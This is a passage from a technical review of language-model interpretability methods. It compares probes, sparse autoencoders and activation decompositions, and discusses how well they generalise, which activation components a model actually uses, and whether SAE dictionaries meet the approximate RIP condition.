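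Unsupervised methods are more useful when no one knows what to look for. Shafran and colleagues asked a language model whether each of 670 clouds shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. For 61% of the clouds, at least one neighbour did, and together such groups covered broader topics, such as emotions. A probe could not have found these groups, because it needs a label in advance. A researcher can use a decomposition to propose a concept, then test the concept on fresh labelled text with a probe or a procedure such as knockoff selection.

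Both approaches have difficulty with new data. Appapogu and colleagues fitted each method on data that left out some animals, or a whole category such as mammals. On Gemma-3-1B, steering with the probe's region produced 66 mentions of animals absent from the training examples, compared with 36 for SAEs. This shows that a region can extend to new members of a concept, but not that a probe will remain accurate on a new kind of text.

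Hoeffding's margin for a probe's accuracy applies only to texts drawn in the same way as the test set, and Nelson and colleagues likewise make no claim about their SAEs outside the training distribution. Researchers can meet the probe's assumption by sampling independent test texts, but the SAEs on Pythia have a much higher reconstruction error than their guarantee allows. The probe's guarantee, however, covers only one concept and does not show how the model represents it.

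### What the model needs from an activation

Probes and decompositions may also preserve much more than the model uses. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) studied seven models with up to about a billion parameters. They split the models' activations into components, using singular value decomposition, independent component analysis and two related methods, and then learned which components to keep for different purposes.

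Preserving what a simple decoder could predict from the activation required keeping 83% of the components, counting partly kept ones as fractions. Only 6.6% were needed to preserve the model's own output, with a drop in accuracy of 0.8 percentage points. Activations reconstructed from this smaller set were barely closer to the originals than the average activation was. Components that explain most of the variance, or that a decoder can use, may therefore contribute little to the model's prediction.

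The 6.6% may understate what the model needs. Bernas and colleagues recorded one token position per text, and if they edited only that position, later layers could have retrieved the lost information from other positions. The percentages also depend on a penalty for keeping components, which was the same for every purpose.

### Checking assumptions in larger models

Nelson and colleagues measured the approximate RIP in Pythia-160M and DINOv2, both small by current standards. Ghosh and colleagues matched SAE features in larger models, up to Qwen3-8B, and Appapogu and colleagues steered models up to Gemma-3-27B, but neither study tested the assumption that a dictionary satisfies the approximate RIP.

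The same method would work for more pairs of texts. For each pair, a researcher needs only the SAE's codes and the dot products between the active directions. With 40 active features per text, these dot products form a matrix with at most 80 rows and columns, and its smallest and largest eigenvalues give the constant in the theorem. Checking many pairs would show how often the condition fails, although no sample can prove that it never does.

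Activations with more entries should make this condition easier to satisfy, because they leave more room to spread out the directions. For random directions with 80 features active per text, the average score falls from about 0.21 with 768 entries to 0.07 with 2,304. The limit on reconstruction error does not become easier to meet in the same way. It depends on the number of active features, and allowing more of them can improve the reconstruction but also lowers the limit. At 80 active features, the limit is at most 0.0047 for activations of length 1, while an SAE that explains 90% of the squared length leaves an error of about 0.32.
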